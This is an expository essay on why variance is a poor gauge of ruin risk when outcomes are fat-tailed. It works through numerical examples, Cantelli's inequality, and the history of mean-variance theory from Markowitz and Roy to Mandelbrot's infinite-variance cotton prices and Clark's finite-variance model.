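# Why variance is a poor measure of exposure to catastrophe when outcomes are fat-tailed

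## What variance measures, and how a rare ruin can hide in it

Variance measures how widely outcomes spread around their average. Investors have treated it as the standard measure of risk since the 1950s. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, later adopted it to penalise erratic behaviour. People in both fields hope that reducing variance also reduces the chance of a nasty surprise. That is roughly true for many everyday risks, but it can be badly wrong when the harm comes from one rare and enormous loss, because a course of action can have a small variance and still carry such a loss. Finance has a long record of such failures, including the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and the banking crisis of 2008, and that record matters to anyone who hopes to use variance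 to keep AI systems away from catastrophe.

### The vocabulary

When an action's result is an uncertain number, such as dollars won or lost, the mean is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, using the same weights. Variance is in squared dollars, so people usually take its square root, the standard deviation, which is in dollars. A fair coin toss for a gain or loss of $1 has a mean of $0, a variance of 1 squared dollar and a standard deviation of $1.

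The mean and variance of a normal distribution, or bell curve, determine the whole distribution, so anyone who knows that outcomes are normal can use these two numbers to calculate the probability of a disaster of any size. About 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two, and the probability of more extreme outcomes falls very quickly. Much of the trouble with variance comes from treating other distributions as if their mean and variance also determined the probability of disaster.

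The tail of a distribution is the part that holds its rare, extreme outcomes. A fat-tailed distribution makes such outcomes far more likely than a normal one does. The term is used loosely, and Taleb (2018) lists several competing definitions in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, including one based on how much of the total a single observation accounts for. Typically, the chance of exceeding a given size falls as a power of that size, and this power is called the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. With an exponent of 3, doubling the size of a loss divides the chance of exceeding it by eight, however large the loss already was, compared with only four for an exponent of 2.

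When the tail exponent is 2 or less, the variance is infinite. Each doubling of the loss multiplies its square by four and divides its probability by at most four. Each doubling therefore adds at least as much to the average squared loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

Ruin is a loss after which the agent, firm or society cannot continue or recover. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, take the idea from insurance mathematics and give the example of a gambler who loses an entire fortune and cannot return to the game. Ruin is distinct from fat tails, though the two often come up together, and the example that follows has ruin without fat tails.

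### Two policies

Policy A gains 1 with probability 0.999999 and loses 1,000 with probability one in a million. That loss is ruin, like an explosion that destroys an industrial plant, and earlier gains can't undo it. Policy B's outcome is normally distributed with a mean of 0.999 and a standard deviation of 2.

A's mean is 0.999999 × 1 − 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.998999, which matches B's mean to three decimal places. A's gain lies 0.001001 above its mean, and its loss lies about 1,001 below. Squared and weighted by probability, these deviations contribute about 0.000001 and 1.002, so A's variance is about 1.002, while B's is 4. Anyone who chooses by lower variance when the means match therefore chooses A. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation, another common way to score a gamble, gives the same ranking, with about 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B.

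A also looks better from day to day, because it pays out 1 over and over while B loses something on about 31% of its uses. But for practical purposes, only A can cause ruin. B's chance of losing 1,000 in a single use is below 1 in 10^54,000, and the chance that its running total ever falls to −1,000 is below 1 in 10^216.

One use of A carries a one-in-a-million risk of ruin, but the risk grows to about 0.1% over a thousand uses, 9.5% over 100,000, and 63% over a million. Taleb and colleagues use this arithmetic to support a general rule that any genuine risk of total ruin should be treated as if it were inevitable. That rule seems too strong, since it assumes that the exposure continues indefinitely and the risk per use does not fall. If each use of A carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below two in a million however many times A was used. Still, a trading desk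 or a piece of software that runs the same policy a thousand times a day reaches a million uses in under three years, and nothing makes the risk halve with each use.

### What a variance figure does guarantee

Variance does put a ceiling on the chance of disaster. For any distribution at all, the probability that an outcome falls at least k below its mean is at most

variance / (variance + k²).

This is Cantelli's inequality, published in 1928. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022) give a short proof in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*. Let Z be the shortfall below the mean, measured in standard deviations, so that Z has mean 0 and variance 1, and let v be a positive threshold. Whenever Z is at least v, (1 + vZ)/(1 + v²) is at least 1, and so is its square. Because the square is never negative, the probability that Z reaches v cannot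 exceed the square's average. That average is (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)² = 1/(1 + v²), which is Cantelli's upper bound for a threshold of v standard deviations.

Ion and colleagues also show that for each threshold exactly one standardised distribution reaches the ceiling, and that it takes only two values. Policy A has this form. Its ruin lies 1,000.999 below its mean, so k² is about 1,001,999 and the ceiling is 1.002/(1.002 + 1,001,999), or one in a million, which is exactly A's probability of ruin. No policy with A's mean and variance has a higher chance of losing 1,000 or more.

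At ten standard deviations below the mean, the ceiling is 1/101, or about 1%. Under a normal distribution with the same variance, the probability is about 8 in 10^24, which is smaller by a factor of roughly 10^21. Knowing a little about the distribution's shape doesn't lower the ceiling much. By the bounds that Ion and colleagues tabulate, it is 1 in 200 for a symmetric distribution and 1 in 450 for one that is symmetric and has a single peak. So an analyst who knows the variance exactly, and knows that the distribution is vaguely bell-shaped, still cannot rule out a 1-in-450 chance of a ten-standard-deviation loss. The figure of 8 in 10^24 comes almost entirely from the assumption of normality rather than from the variance.

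By the same inequality, a variance of no more than about 0.001 is enough to guarantee that the chance of a loss 1,001 below the mean is at most one in a billion. Policy B's variance is about 4,000 times that limit, yet B is perfectly safe. A low enough variance does guarantee safety, but anyone who relies on that guarantee alone will reject many harmless options.

### Equal variance, different tails

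Policy A is an extreme and arguably contrived case, but a milder example makes the same point. The Student t distribution is a bell-shaped curve with a parameter called degrees of freedom. With 3 degrees of freedom, it has a tail exponent of 3 and a finite variance, so we can rescale it to have the same variance as a normal distribution. The chances of falling at least a given distance below the mean are then as follows.

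| Distance below the mean | Normal | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | Cantelli's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 2.0% | 20% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 5 standard deviations | 3 in 10 million | 1.6 in 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 10 standard deviations | 8 in 10^24 | 2 in 10,000 | 1% |

The fat-tailed t distribution lands more than one standard deviation from the mean, in either direction, about 18% of the time, against 32% for the normal. An observer with a few weeks of data would probably pick it as the safer one. But deviations beyond about three standard deviations are clearly more likely under the t, and the gap widens rapidly further out. Between five and ten standard deviations, the probability of a larger deviation falls by a factor of about eight for the t, as its exponent implies, and about 4 × 10^16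 for the normal.

If two distributions have the same variance and one has more extreme outcomes, it must have smaller deviations elsewhere. Statisticians describe this as moving probability out of the "shoulders" of the curve, the regions around one standard deviation from the mean, into both the centre and the tails. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) reviews this interpretation and adds the example of a distribution that takes only three values, 0 and two opposite extremes. It has no tail in the power-law sense, since nothing can exceed the extremes. Yet as the extremes become rarer, they lie more and more standard deviations from the mean, without limit. Policy A likewise can never lose more than 1,000, so it is not fat-tailed in the strict sense, but its ruin lies 1,000 standard deviations below its mean.

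Real markets show the gap too. The S&P 500, an American share index, has a daily standard deviation of 1.1%. If its returns followed a normal curve, a once-in-a-millennium daily loss would be $45 on $1,000. VoxEU's *Here be dragons* (2017) reports an actual loss of $229 on 19 October 1987.

### Where exactly variance fails

The true variance, meaning the variance of the real distribution and not an estimate from data, does account for the tail, because squaring gives large losses extra weight. In policy A, the one-in-a-million loss supplies more than 99.999% of the variance but lowers the mean by only about a thousandth. If that loss rises from 1,000 to 10,000, A's variance rises to about 100, and anyone choosing by lower variance correctly picks B.

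Three complaints do survive. They are worth keeping apart, because a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

#### Ruin trades against ordinary noise

Variance adds everything into one sum. A's chance of ruin contributes about 1.002 to that sum, almost exactly what a coin toss for a gain or loss of 1 would contribute, though nobody would regard the two as interchangeable. Suppose a designer adds an independent one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 to policy B. The variance rises from 4 to 5. Reducing B's everyday standard deviation from 2 to 1.73 then brings the variance back to 4, but does not remove the chance of ruin.

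The problem remains even if the designer knows every probability exactly. Putting more weight on variance relative to the mean doesn't help either. A has the lower variance, so a heavier weight only strengthens the case for A.

Squaring also discards the direction of a surprise. Reflect policy A about its mean and the result is a policy that yields 0.998 nearly always and, one time in a million, a windfall of about 1,002. It has the same mean as A and the same variance, and it cannot ruin anyone. No rule that looks only at those two numbers can tell the windfall from the explosion. (Measures that average only the worst outcomes, such as expected shortfall, can.)

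#### The data leave out disasters that have not happened yet

In practice hardly anyone knows the true variance, so people rely on the sample variance, an estimate computed from the outcomes so far. If policy A runs 10,000 times, there is a 99% probability that every outcome is a gain of 1. The sample variance is then exactly zero, and A appears to carry no risk. In most of the remaining cases ruin occurs once, and the sample variance is about 100. The true variance is 1.002, and an estimate from 10,000 trials cannot be close to it.

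Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assembling such evidence, recommends the "rule of three", which says that if an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. Ten thousand runs of A without ruin are therefore compatible with a ruin probability as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the real one. At that probability the true variance would be about 300, while the sample variance is zero. It would take three million runs without ruin to lower the upper limit to one in a million, and A has only a 5% chance of lasting that long. Taleb and colleagues point out that evidence of ruin comes too late by definition.

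Fat-tailed quantities have a milder form of this problem, since some of their extremes have occurred but worse ones are still to come. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) fits a tail to historical data on violent conflict and finds that the standard deviation implied by the fit is about three times the sample figure, which makes the implied variance eight or nine times the sample variance. The exact ratio depends on the fitted curve and on an assumed upper limit to the size of a conflict, and the paper urges caution with the number. We can be more confident that the sample figure is too low. In simulations where the correct answer was available for comparison, *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) found that estimates based on limited samples from heavy-tailed distributions clearly understated the probability of rare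 events. In one comparison, the heavy-tailed cases needed a million observations to do about as well as the light-tailed cases did with a thousand.

#### The estimate settles slowly, or never

Under fat tails, waiting for more data is a weak remedy for a disaster missing from the sample, even where extremes are survivable and occur regularly. The sample variance is an average of squares, and squaring halves the tail exponent. Outcomes with an exponent of 3 have squares with an exponent of 1.5, so those squares have infinite variance. Occasionally, one new observation outweighs thousands of old ones and shifts the estimate substantially.

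*Sample autocovariances of long-memory time series* (Horváth and Kokoszka, 2008) sets out how fast the error in a sample variance shrinks as data accumulate. When extremes are mild and outcomes do not depend too strongly on the distant past, the error falls like N^(−1/2), where N is the number of observations, so four times the data halves it. When the tail exponent α lies between 2 and 4, the error falls only roughly like N^(2/α − 1). Halving it then takes eight times the data at an exponent of 3, and 32 times at 2.5. An analyst with ten years of prices would need 40 years of them to halve the error in the mild case, 80 at an exponent of 3 and 320 at 2.5, and over 320 years the market itself would surely have changed. Long memory, where old outcomes keep influencing new ones, can make the error shrink even more slowly.

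So a finite variance doesn't guarantee that a sample will give reliable estimates, even of the mean. Taleb calculates that a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom needs 120 observations to estimate its mean as accurately as 30 do for a normal distribution. A one-sided power law with the same exponent needs 543.

When the tail exponent is between 1 and 2, the distribution has no finite variance. The sample variance is still finite, because any finite list of numbers has a finite variance, so an analyst can't see the problem from the result alone. Horváth and Kokoszka note that in this range the estimate is not bounded in probability. It drifts upward without limit as the data accumulate, so an analyst who collects twice as much data should expect a larger estimate but not a more accurate one.

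## 1952 to 1970: how variance became the measure of risk, and when it works

The economists who made variance the standard measure of risk left the problem of estimating it for later. Harry Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952) divided investing into two stages, forming beliefs about how securities will perform and then choosing a portfolio based on those beliefs, and dealt only with the second. Markowitz wrote that he had read "only the first page of the first chapter" on how to form the beliefs. For the next two decades, economists therefore argued mostly about whether variance is a good guide for someone who already knows the probabilities.

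### Markowitz's portfolio problem

Markowitz rejected a standard rule at the time, that investors should maximise expected return, because it never gives them a reason to diversify. An investor who follows it puts everything into the security with the highest expected return or, if several tie, has no reason to prefer a mixture. He also rejected the claim that investors who spread their money widely enough can rely on the law of large numbers to remove the risk, because securities rise and fall together too much.

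His own rule treats a high mean as good and a high variance as bad. If Xᵢ is the fraction of the money in security i, the portfolio's mean is the average of the securities' means, weighted by these fractions. Its variance is

V = Σᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢ Xⱼ σᵢⱼ,

where σᵢⱼ is the covariance of securities i and j, the average product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive when the two tend to do well and badly together. The covariance of a security with itself is its variance.

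Estrada (2007), in *Mean-Semivariance Optimization*, gives figures for two share indices from 1997 to 2006. The American S&P 500 returned 8.3% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 17.8%. Japan's Nikkei 225 returned 1.6% with a standard deviation of 24.1%, and the covariance was 0.0163. For a portfolio with 80% in the S&P and 20% in the Nikkei, the variance is

0.8² × 0.178² + 0.2² × 0.241² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.0163 = 0.0278,

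so the standard deviation is 16.7%. Moving a fifth of the money into the more volatile index makes the whole less volatile, at the price of a lower average return, 6.9%. The standard deviation bottoms out at 16.6% with about 27% in the Nikkei. Past that point the investor gets less return and more variance. Markowitz called a portfolio efficient if no other offers a higher mean for the same variance or a lower variance for the same mean. Here the efficient portfolios are those with between 0 and 27% in the Nikkei, and the choice among them is a matter of taste.

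The covariances often matter more than the number of holdings. Markowitz remarked that sixty railway securities make a less diversified portfolio than the same sum spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing. If every security has a standard deviation of 30%, a portfolio of sixty equal holdings with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair has a standard deviation of 21.4%. With ten equal holdings and a correlation of 0.1, the portfolio's standard deviation is 13.1%.

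### Why variance and not semivariance

An analyst with 100 securities needs 100 means, 100 variances and 4,950 covariances. With those in hand, the formula gives the mean and variance of any mixture, and nothing else about the shape of the distributions enters. That is a large convenience, and it probably did more for variance than any argument that variance is what investors fear. The 1952 paper has little to offer on that point. Markowitz called variance a well-known measure of dispersion and observed that putting "variance of return" for "risk" in most financial writing would hardly change the apparent meaning. He also thought the rule suited investment better than speculation, since gamblers may care about the third moment, the average cubed deviation from the mean. (The third moment would also separate policy A, with its rare ruin, from its mirror image with a rare windfall.)

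In his 1959 book, Markowitz devoted a chapter to semivariance, the average squared shortfall below a chosen benchmark, which leaves out gains. Estrada quotes his view that semivariance tends to produce better portfolios, but that variance has the advantage in "cost, convenience, and familiarity". Computing the efficient portfolios with semivariance took two to four times as long and required the whole joint distribution of returns.

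In Estrada's example with two indices and a benchmark of zero, only losing years count. The 80–20 portfolio lost money in 2000, 2001 and 2002, but one with 10% in the S&P and 90% in the Nikkei also lost money in 1997 and 1998. Changing the mixture can change which years count, so the analyst has to recalculate the inputs for each mixture, whereas the covariance is 0.0163 for all of them.

Using semivariance instead would have only partly solved the problem of hidden ruin. Measured from the mean, semivariance is about 1.0 for policy A and 2 for the harmless policy B, so A still looks safer. Measured from zero, it is 1.0 for A and 0.84 for B, so A looks slightly riskier.

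### Roy's safety-first rule

A few months after Markowitz's paper, the Cambridge economist A. D. Roy published a rule that starts from disaster. Roy's investor picks a disaster level d and chooses the assets that minimise the probability of ending at or below it. But an investor who knows only the mean m and the standard deviation σ can't calculate that probability. Roy therefore turned to Chebyshev's inequality, by which the probability is at most

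σ² / (m − d)²,

and minimised this ceiling instead. That amounts to maximising (m − d)/σ, the distance from the mean to disaster in standard deviations. (Cantelli's inequality gives a tighter ceiling but the same ranking.)

Roy set out to avoid ruin, but his ratio uses only the mean and variance of returns. If returns are normal, the portfolio with the highest ratio also has the lowest probability of disaster. When the disaster level d is the return on a safe asset, the ratio is what investors now call the Sharpe ratio. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts Roy's criterion to non-normal returns by adding corrections for higher moments, and recovers the Sharpe ratio when returns are normal.

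For other distributions, minimising the ceiling on the chance of disaster can favour the policy with the higher chance of disaster. With the same two policies and a disaster level of −1,000, the ceiling is about one in a million for A and four in a million for B, so Roy's ratio favours A. Yet A's chance of disaster is as high as its ceiling, while B's is practically zero. Minimising the ceiling is still defensible for someone who knows only the mean and variance, since the ceiling is all that person can guarantee.

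### When the mean and variance are enough

Many economists judge rules like these by expected utility theory. In this theory, each possible level of wealth has a number called its utility, and a rational person picks the option with the highest average utility. Someone is risk-averse if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, which makes the graph of utility concave. Markowitz's rule agrees exactly with this theory under either of two conditions.

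One case in which variance works as the measure of risk is when utility is quadratic, say U(w) = w − bw², where w is wealth and b is positive. If wealth has mean m and variance σ², the average of w² is σ² + m², so expected utility is m − b(σ² + m²). No other feature of the distribution matters, however fat its tails. But quadratic utility is an odd assumption, because it peaks at w = 1/(2b), and beyond that more money makes the person worse off.

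The other condition restricts the outcomes but allows any utility function. If every available option has the form m + σZ, where Z is the same standardised random variable for each, then expected utility is the average of U(m + σZ), which depends only on m and σ. Raising σ moves every outcome proportionally further from the mean. When utility is concave, the larger losses reduce expected utility by more than the larger gains raise it, so every risk-averse person prefers a smaller σ for a given mean.

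When the options are portfolios, every mixture of the assets must also have this common shape. Jointly normal returns meet this condition, as does the wider elliptical family, whose contours of equal probability density are ellipses, or ellipsoids in more dimensions. The family includes a joint version of the Student t distribution. If returns follow that distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, every portfolio has a tail exponent of 3. Of two such portfolios with the same mean, the one with the lower variance is less likely to fall below any given return under that mean. Variance can therefore rank portfolios by risk even when tails are fat, provided its true value is known and finite. It misleads when the options differ in shape, as A and B do.

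### The objections of 1969 and 1970

In 1969 the Norwegian economist Karl Borch argued that nobody can consistently draw indifference curves, the lines joining equally attractive combinations of mean and standard deviation. *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) revisits this argument, which was once celebrated but is now little known. Suppose an investor is indifferent between a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. A coin toss for 0 or 2 has the first pair of values, and one for 0 or 4 has the second. The investor must then be indifferent between the two tosses, even though the second pays the same on one side of the coin and twice as much on the other. Borch showed how to construct a similar pair of gambles for any two points on an upward-sloping indifference curve.

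An investor with quadratic utility avoids the contradiction only by accepting that more wealth can be worse. If the utility of wealth w is w − bw², with b = 1/6, utility peaks at a wealth of 3, and wealth of 2 is as good as wealth of 4. Variance is a safer measure when returns are elliptically distributed, because the investor then never has to choose between gambles with two outcomes.

Martin Feldstein objected, also in 1969, that a two-parameter distribution for each asset is not enough, because a portfolio of those assets may not have the same kind of distribution. For example, if two assets have lognormal returns, meaning that the logarithm of each is normally distributed, the weighted sum of those returns is generally not lognormal.

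Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, went further and asked what it means for one option, Y, to be riskier than another, X, with the same mean. They considered these definitions:

- Y has the same distribution as X plus noise that averages zero whatever value X takes.
- Every risk-averse person prefers X to Y, or at least does not prefer Y.
- Y results from X by shifting probability from the centre to the tails without moving the mean.

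They proved that, for outcomes within a bounded range, all of these are equivalent to one another but not to having a higher variance. If Y is riskier in their sense, it also has a higher variance, but Y can have a higher variance without being riskier in their sense.

Their proof gives a usable test. The average shortfall below a threshold is the average amount by which outcomes fall short of it, with the shortfall counted as zero for outcomes above it. Y is riskier than X only if Y's average shortfall is at least as large as X's at every threshold.

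Someone with wealth of 100 must choose between two options, each with a mean change of zero. Option C gains 0.1 with probability 0.999 and loses 99.9 with probability 0.001. Option D is a coin toss for a gain or loss of 4. C's variance is 9.99 and D's is 16. The average shortfall below 100 is 0.1 for C and 2 for D, but the average shortfall below 50 is 0.05 for C and zero for D. So neither option is riskier by the Rothschild–Stiglitz test, and risk-averse people can reasonably disagree about which to take. Someone with quadratic utility takes C because its variance is lower. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would give up 0.59 to avoid C but only 0.08 to avoid D, so they take D.

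Variance hides the loss because it combines shortfalls at every threshold. When two options have equal means, the difference in their variances is twice the difference in their average shortfalls, added up over all thresholds. D has the higher variance because its larger average shortfalls at thresholds near 100 outweigh C's larger ones at lower thresholds, all the way down.

The better definition leaves many pairs of distributions unranked, while variance ranks any two distributions whose variances are finite. Rothschild and Stiglitz conceded that a definition must also be useful, and cited James Tobin's complaint that critics of mean and variance owed economists a workable alternative.

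### The defence by approximation

Aivazian, Callen and Krinsky, in *Mean-Variance Utility Functions and the Demand for Risky Assets*, credit Haim Levy and Markowitz with rescuing the approach from the "limbo" into which Borch and others had cast it. Levy and Markowitz's 1979 defence gave up on exactness. If returns do not spread too widely around their mean E, then

expected utility ≈ U(E) + ½U″(E)V,

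where U″, the second derivative, measures how sharply the utility curve bends. An investor can then do nearly as well with the mean and variance as with the full distribution.

Levy and Markowitz tested this against historical returns, and Markowitz (2012) summarises the results in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*. Across the annual returns of 149 investment companies, the correlation between expected logarithmic utility and its approximation was 0.997. For 97 individual stocks it was only 0.880, but it rose to 0.995 with monthly returns and to 0.998 for small portfolios of five or six stocks. For one extremely cautious utility function, the correlation was only 0.447. Levy and Markowitz dismissed that function as pathological because an investor who had it would prefer a certain 10% return to a gamble with equal chances of a zero return and a blank cheque.

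Later work mostly supported them. *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984) extended the test from a finite list of funds to the infinite set of portfolios an investor can build. In *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, Whelan (2026) derived a portfolio proportional to Markowitz's without assuming quadratic utility or elliptical returns, and found that a third-order term barely changed its composition. Markowitz also challenged advocates of other risk measures, such as expected shortfall, to show that theirs approximate expected utility better. That demand is fair, and it is hard to meet for diversified portfolios with ordinary returns.

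The accuracy of this approximation depends on the range of returns, though. For logarithmic utility and a mean return of zero, it replaces log(1 + R) with R − R²/2, where R is the return as a fraction.

| Return | Logarithmic utility | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| +40% | 0.336 | 0.320 |
| −10% | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| −30% | −0.357 | −0.345 |
| −50% | −0.693 | −0.625 |
| −90% | −2.303 | −1.305 |
| −99.9% | −6.908 | −1.498 |
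| −100% | minus infinity | −1.500 |

The approximation stays within 5% of the true value for returns between a 30% loss and a 40% gain. It fails near total loss, because the parabola falls only to −1.5 at a return of −100%, while the logarithm falls without limit. The approximation gives the correct price of avoiding the gamble for option D, 0.08, but gives 0.05 instead of 0.59 for option C.

Markowitz knew about this danger. He reports that three of six approximations to expected logarithmic utility, including the one above centred on the mean, did well even on the extreme moves of the German and Japanese stock markets in the twentieth century. That is good evidence that variance can be a useful measure of risk even when losses are severe, as long as they are well short of total. But the 1979 test treated the historical record as the true distribution, so a disaster missing from the record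 could not count against variance.

Markowitz also cites work by Robert Grauer showing that the approximation may do poorly for highly leveraged portfolios, those bought largely with borrowed money. Leverage can turn an ordinary fall in prices into a total loss. An investor who borrows nine dollars for every dollar of their own loses everything when the assets fall by 10%.

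## From 1963: Mandelbrot's cotton prices and the dispute over infinite variance

Markowitz's approximation is useful to an investor who knows the variance of returns. In *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot (1963) argued that changes in the price of cotton, and in many other prices, have no finite variance. An investor can always compute a variance from past prices, but on this view the number does not estimate anything.

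Mandelbrot challenged a model that the French mathematician Louis Bachelier had proposed in 1900. Bachelier treated the price of a security as a random walk whose steps are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The variances of independent steps add, so the variance of a price change grows in proportion to the time it covers. The standard deviation grows as the square root of that time, so a typical move over 16 days is four times as large as a typical move over one day. Later writers applied the model to the logarithm of the price, which makes the steps roughly percentage changes.

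In *Mandelbrot and the Stable Paretian Hypothesis* (1963), the economist Eugene Fama set out the usual argument that price changes are normally distributed. A day's price change is the sum of many small changes from one transaction to the next. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is approximately normal if the small changes are independent and share a distribution with finite variance. But real price changes include too many tiny moves and too many huge ones to fit a normal distribution, which Mandelbrot credits the economist Wesley Mitchell with noticing in 1915.

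### The cotton record

Cotton had long price records. Mandelbrot used daily closing prices in New York from 1900 to 1905, a daily index for the United States from 1944 to 1958, mid-month prices from 1880 to 1940, and monthly averages going back to 1816.

One test was to recalculate the sample second moment, the average squared change in the logarithm of the price, as each new day was added. Because the average daily change is close to zero, this is practically the sample variance, which should eventually settle if the true variance is finite. Fama reports that Mandelbrot extended the sample from 1 to 1,300 daily changes and that the second moment kept varying erratically. This suggests that the variance is infinite but doesn't prove it, since a distribution with a tail exponent of 3 has a finite variance and its sample variance can also vary erratically for a very long time.

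The other test used graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes. If the probability of a move larger than u is proportional to u^(−α), the graph is a straight line with slope −α. The cotton curves lay close to a theoretical curve with an exponent of 1.7. At that exponent, doubling u divides the probability by only 3.2. The curves for 1900 and 1950 had nearly the same shape but different scales, so cotton prices had become less volatile, but their distribution was no closer to normal. Even the most extreme monthly changes were in line with the rest of the curve, and Mandelbrot thought that leaving out the Great Depression would change little.

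### Stable distributions

The theoretical curve came from the family of stable distributions, which the French mathematician Paul Lévy had described in the 1920s. A distribution is stable if the sum of independent draws from it has the same distribution as a single draw, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Each stable distribution has an exponent α above 0 and no higher than 2. It is the normal distribution when α = 2 and has power-law tails with tail exponent α when α is below 2.

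If two independent draws have scales s₁ and s₂, the scale s of their sum follows the rule

s^α = s₁^α + s₂^α.

When independent draws from a normal distribution are added, their variances add. More generally, the sum of N independent draws from a stable distribution with exponent α has N^(1/α) times the scale of one draw. With an exponent of 1.7, a typical move over 16 days is therefore 5.1 times as large as a typical daily move, compared with 4 times in Bachelier's model.

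The variance is infinite, as it is for any tail exponent below 2, and the rule for sums gives a short proof. If one draw had a finite variance V, the sum of two independent draws would have variance 2V. But with α = 1.7, the sum has the same distribution as a single draw multiplied by 2^(1/1.7), or about 1.50, which would make its variance about 2.26V. The two figures agree only when α is 2, so the variance cannot be finite here.

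Stable distributions also have a theoretical justification as a model of price changes. If suitably rescaled sums of independent, identically distributed changes converge to a limiting distribution, that distribution is stable. Dropping the assumption of finite variance from the central-limit argument for Bachelier's model therefore leads to Mandelbrot's model.

Mandelbrot also checked this by comparing daily and monthly price changes. For very large moves, the chance of a given change over a month should equal the chance of that change in a day, multiplied by the number of trading days in the month. He first compared daily prices from around 1950 with monthly prices from 1880 to 1940 and got an absurdly large multiple. He attributed this to government price supports around 1950, repeated the exercise with daily prices from around 1900, and got 18, somewhat below the actual number of trading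 days. His explanation is reasonable, but the check is weaker evidence because it passed only after he changed the data.

Under a stable law with infinite variance, the covariances in Markowitz's portfolio formula are not meaningful either. Diversification still helps, but less than it does when returns are normal. Spreading money equally over 16 independent holdings of the same kind reduces the scale of fluctuations to a quarter of a single holding's when returns are normal, and to just under a third when α is 1.7.

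### Jumps, stop-loss orders and least squares

Suppose a price falls by 10 units over two days. If daily changes are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a fall of 5 on each day is about 70 billion times as likely as a fall of 10 on one day and none on the other. If they instead follow a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1 (a stable law with an exponent of 1), the fall of 10 in one day is nearly seven times as likely as the even split. In general, a very large move under a non-normal stable law comes mostly from one or a few jumps.

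That undermines a common way of limiting losses. A stop-loss order instructs a broker to sell once the price falls to a stated level, but it caps the loss only if someone will buy at about that level. Mandelbrot argued that when the price jumps, the prices in between may appear so briefly, and for so few trades, that most such orders go unfilled. In this model the average size of a downward jump of at least 5% is α/(α − 1) times 5%, which is about 12% for an exponent of 1.7. Some jumps would be large enough to force the market to close. Fama drew the same conclusion and added that the danger might explain why many people avoid speculative markets even when the expected gains are large.

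Mandelbrot used price jumps to challenge the economist Sidney Alexander's trading rule of buying after a 5% rise and selling after a 5% fall. Alexander had calculated the profits from daily closing prices, as if a trader could deal at the exact moment the move reached 5%. If prices jump, the trader nearly always buys at a higher price and sells at a lower one than this calculation assumes, so the profit may not be real.

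Infinite variance also undermines least-squares methods, which choose the forecast, or the line through a set of points, with the smallest squared error. If the expected squared error is infinite for every forecast, this criterion cannot rank them. Mandelbrot notes that the French statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé made this objection in 1853. Fama warned that, for this reason, much of the earlier research on speculative prices might be of doubtful value.

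Fama recommended measures that do not square deviations, such as the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. It is finite whenever the exponent is above 1. But giving extremes less weight, which makes a measure easier to estimate, also makes it worse at revealing the risk of ruin. For policy A, with its one-in-a-million loss of 1,000, the mean absolute deviation is about 0.002, against 1.6 for the harmless policy B. A therefore looks 800 times as safe as B by this measure, compared with four times as safe by variance.

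### The retreat from infinite variance

Fama supported the hypothesis in 1963. In his dissertation on the thirty stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, he had found long tails in every case, and three estimation methods gave exponents consistently below 2. But he also identified the hypothesis's main weakness. Statisticians had a complete set of tools for normal distributions, but they had explicit formulas for only a few stable distributions, so they could say almost nothing about how far an estimate of α was likely to be from the true value.

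Mandelbrot's simple model also had a flaw, which he acknowledged. It treated each day's price change as independent of the previous ones, but large changes, up or down, tend to follow large changes, and small changes tend to follow small ones.

Clark (1971) built an alternative from this observation in *A Subordinated Stochastic Process Model with Finite Variance for Speculative Prices*. Each small price change has a finite variance, but the number of small changes in a day is random, and it is higher on days when important news arrives and traders deal briskly. Each day's total change is approximately normal given the number of small changes, but a mixture of quiet and busy days has fatter tails than any normal distribution.

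Clark measured the fatness with kurtosis, the average fourth power of deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution. In the random-time model it is

3 × (1 + variance of v / (mean of v)²),

where v is the amount of "trading time" in a day. More variation in the pace of trading means more kurtosis, while the overall variance stays finite as long as v has a finite mean. (If it does not, the result can be one of Mandelbrot's stable laws, so the two models are closer relatives than they first appear.)

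To test the model, Clark took two samples of 1,000 daily changes in cotton futures prices, from 1947 to 1950 and from 1951 to 1955. The samples had kurtosis of 19 and 20, respectively. Clark then sorted each sample by trading volume into twenty groups of 50 days. Kurtosis within these groups was mostly between 2 and 5, and in 29 of the 40 groups it was within two standard errors of the value for a normal distribution.

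Part of this drop would probably have happened even if the sorting were irrelevant. Mandelbrot had shown that under an infinite-variance stable law the sample kurtosis grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations, so splitting 1,000 days into groups of 50 lowers it. Clark's result for variance is harder to dismiss. In the earlier sample, average volume was about nine times as high in the busiest group as in the quietest, and the variance of price changes was about 120 times as high. Even if variance is finite, an investor who estimates it from quiet days can greatly underestimate the risk on busy ones.

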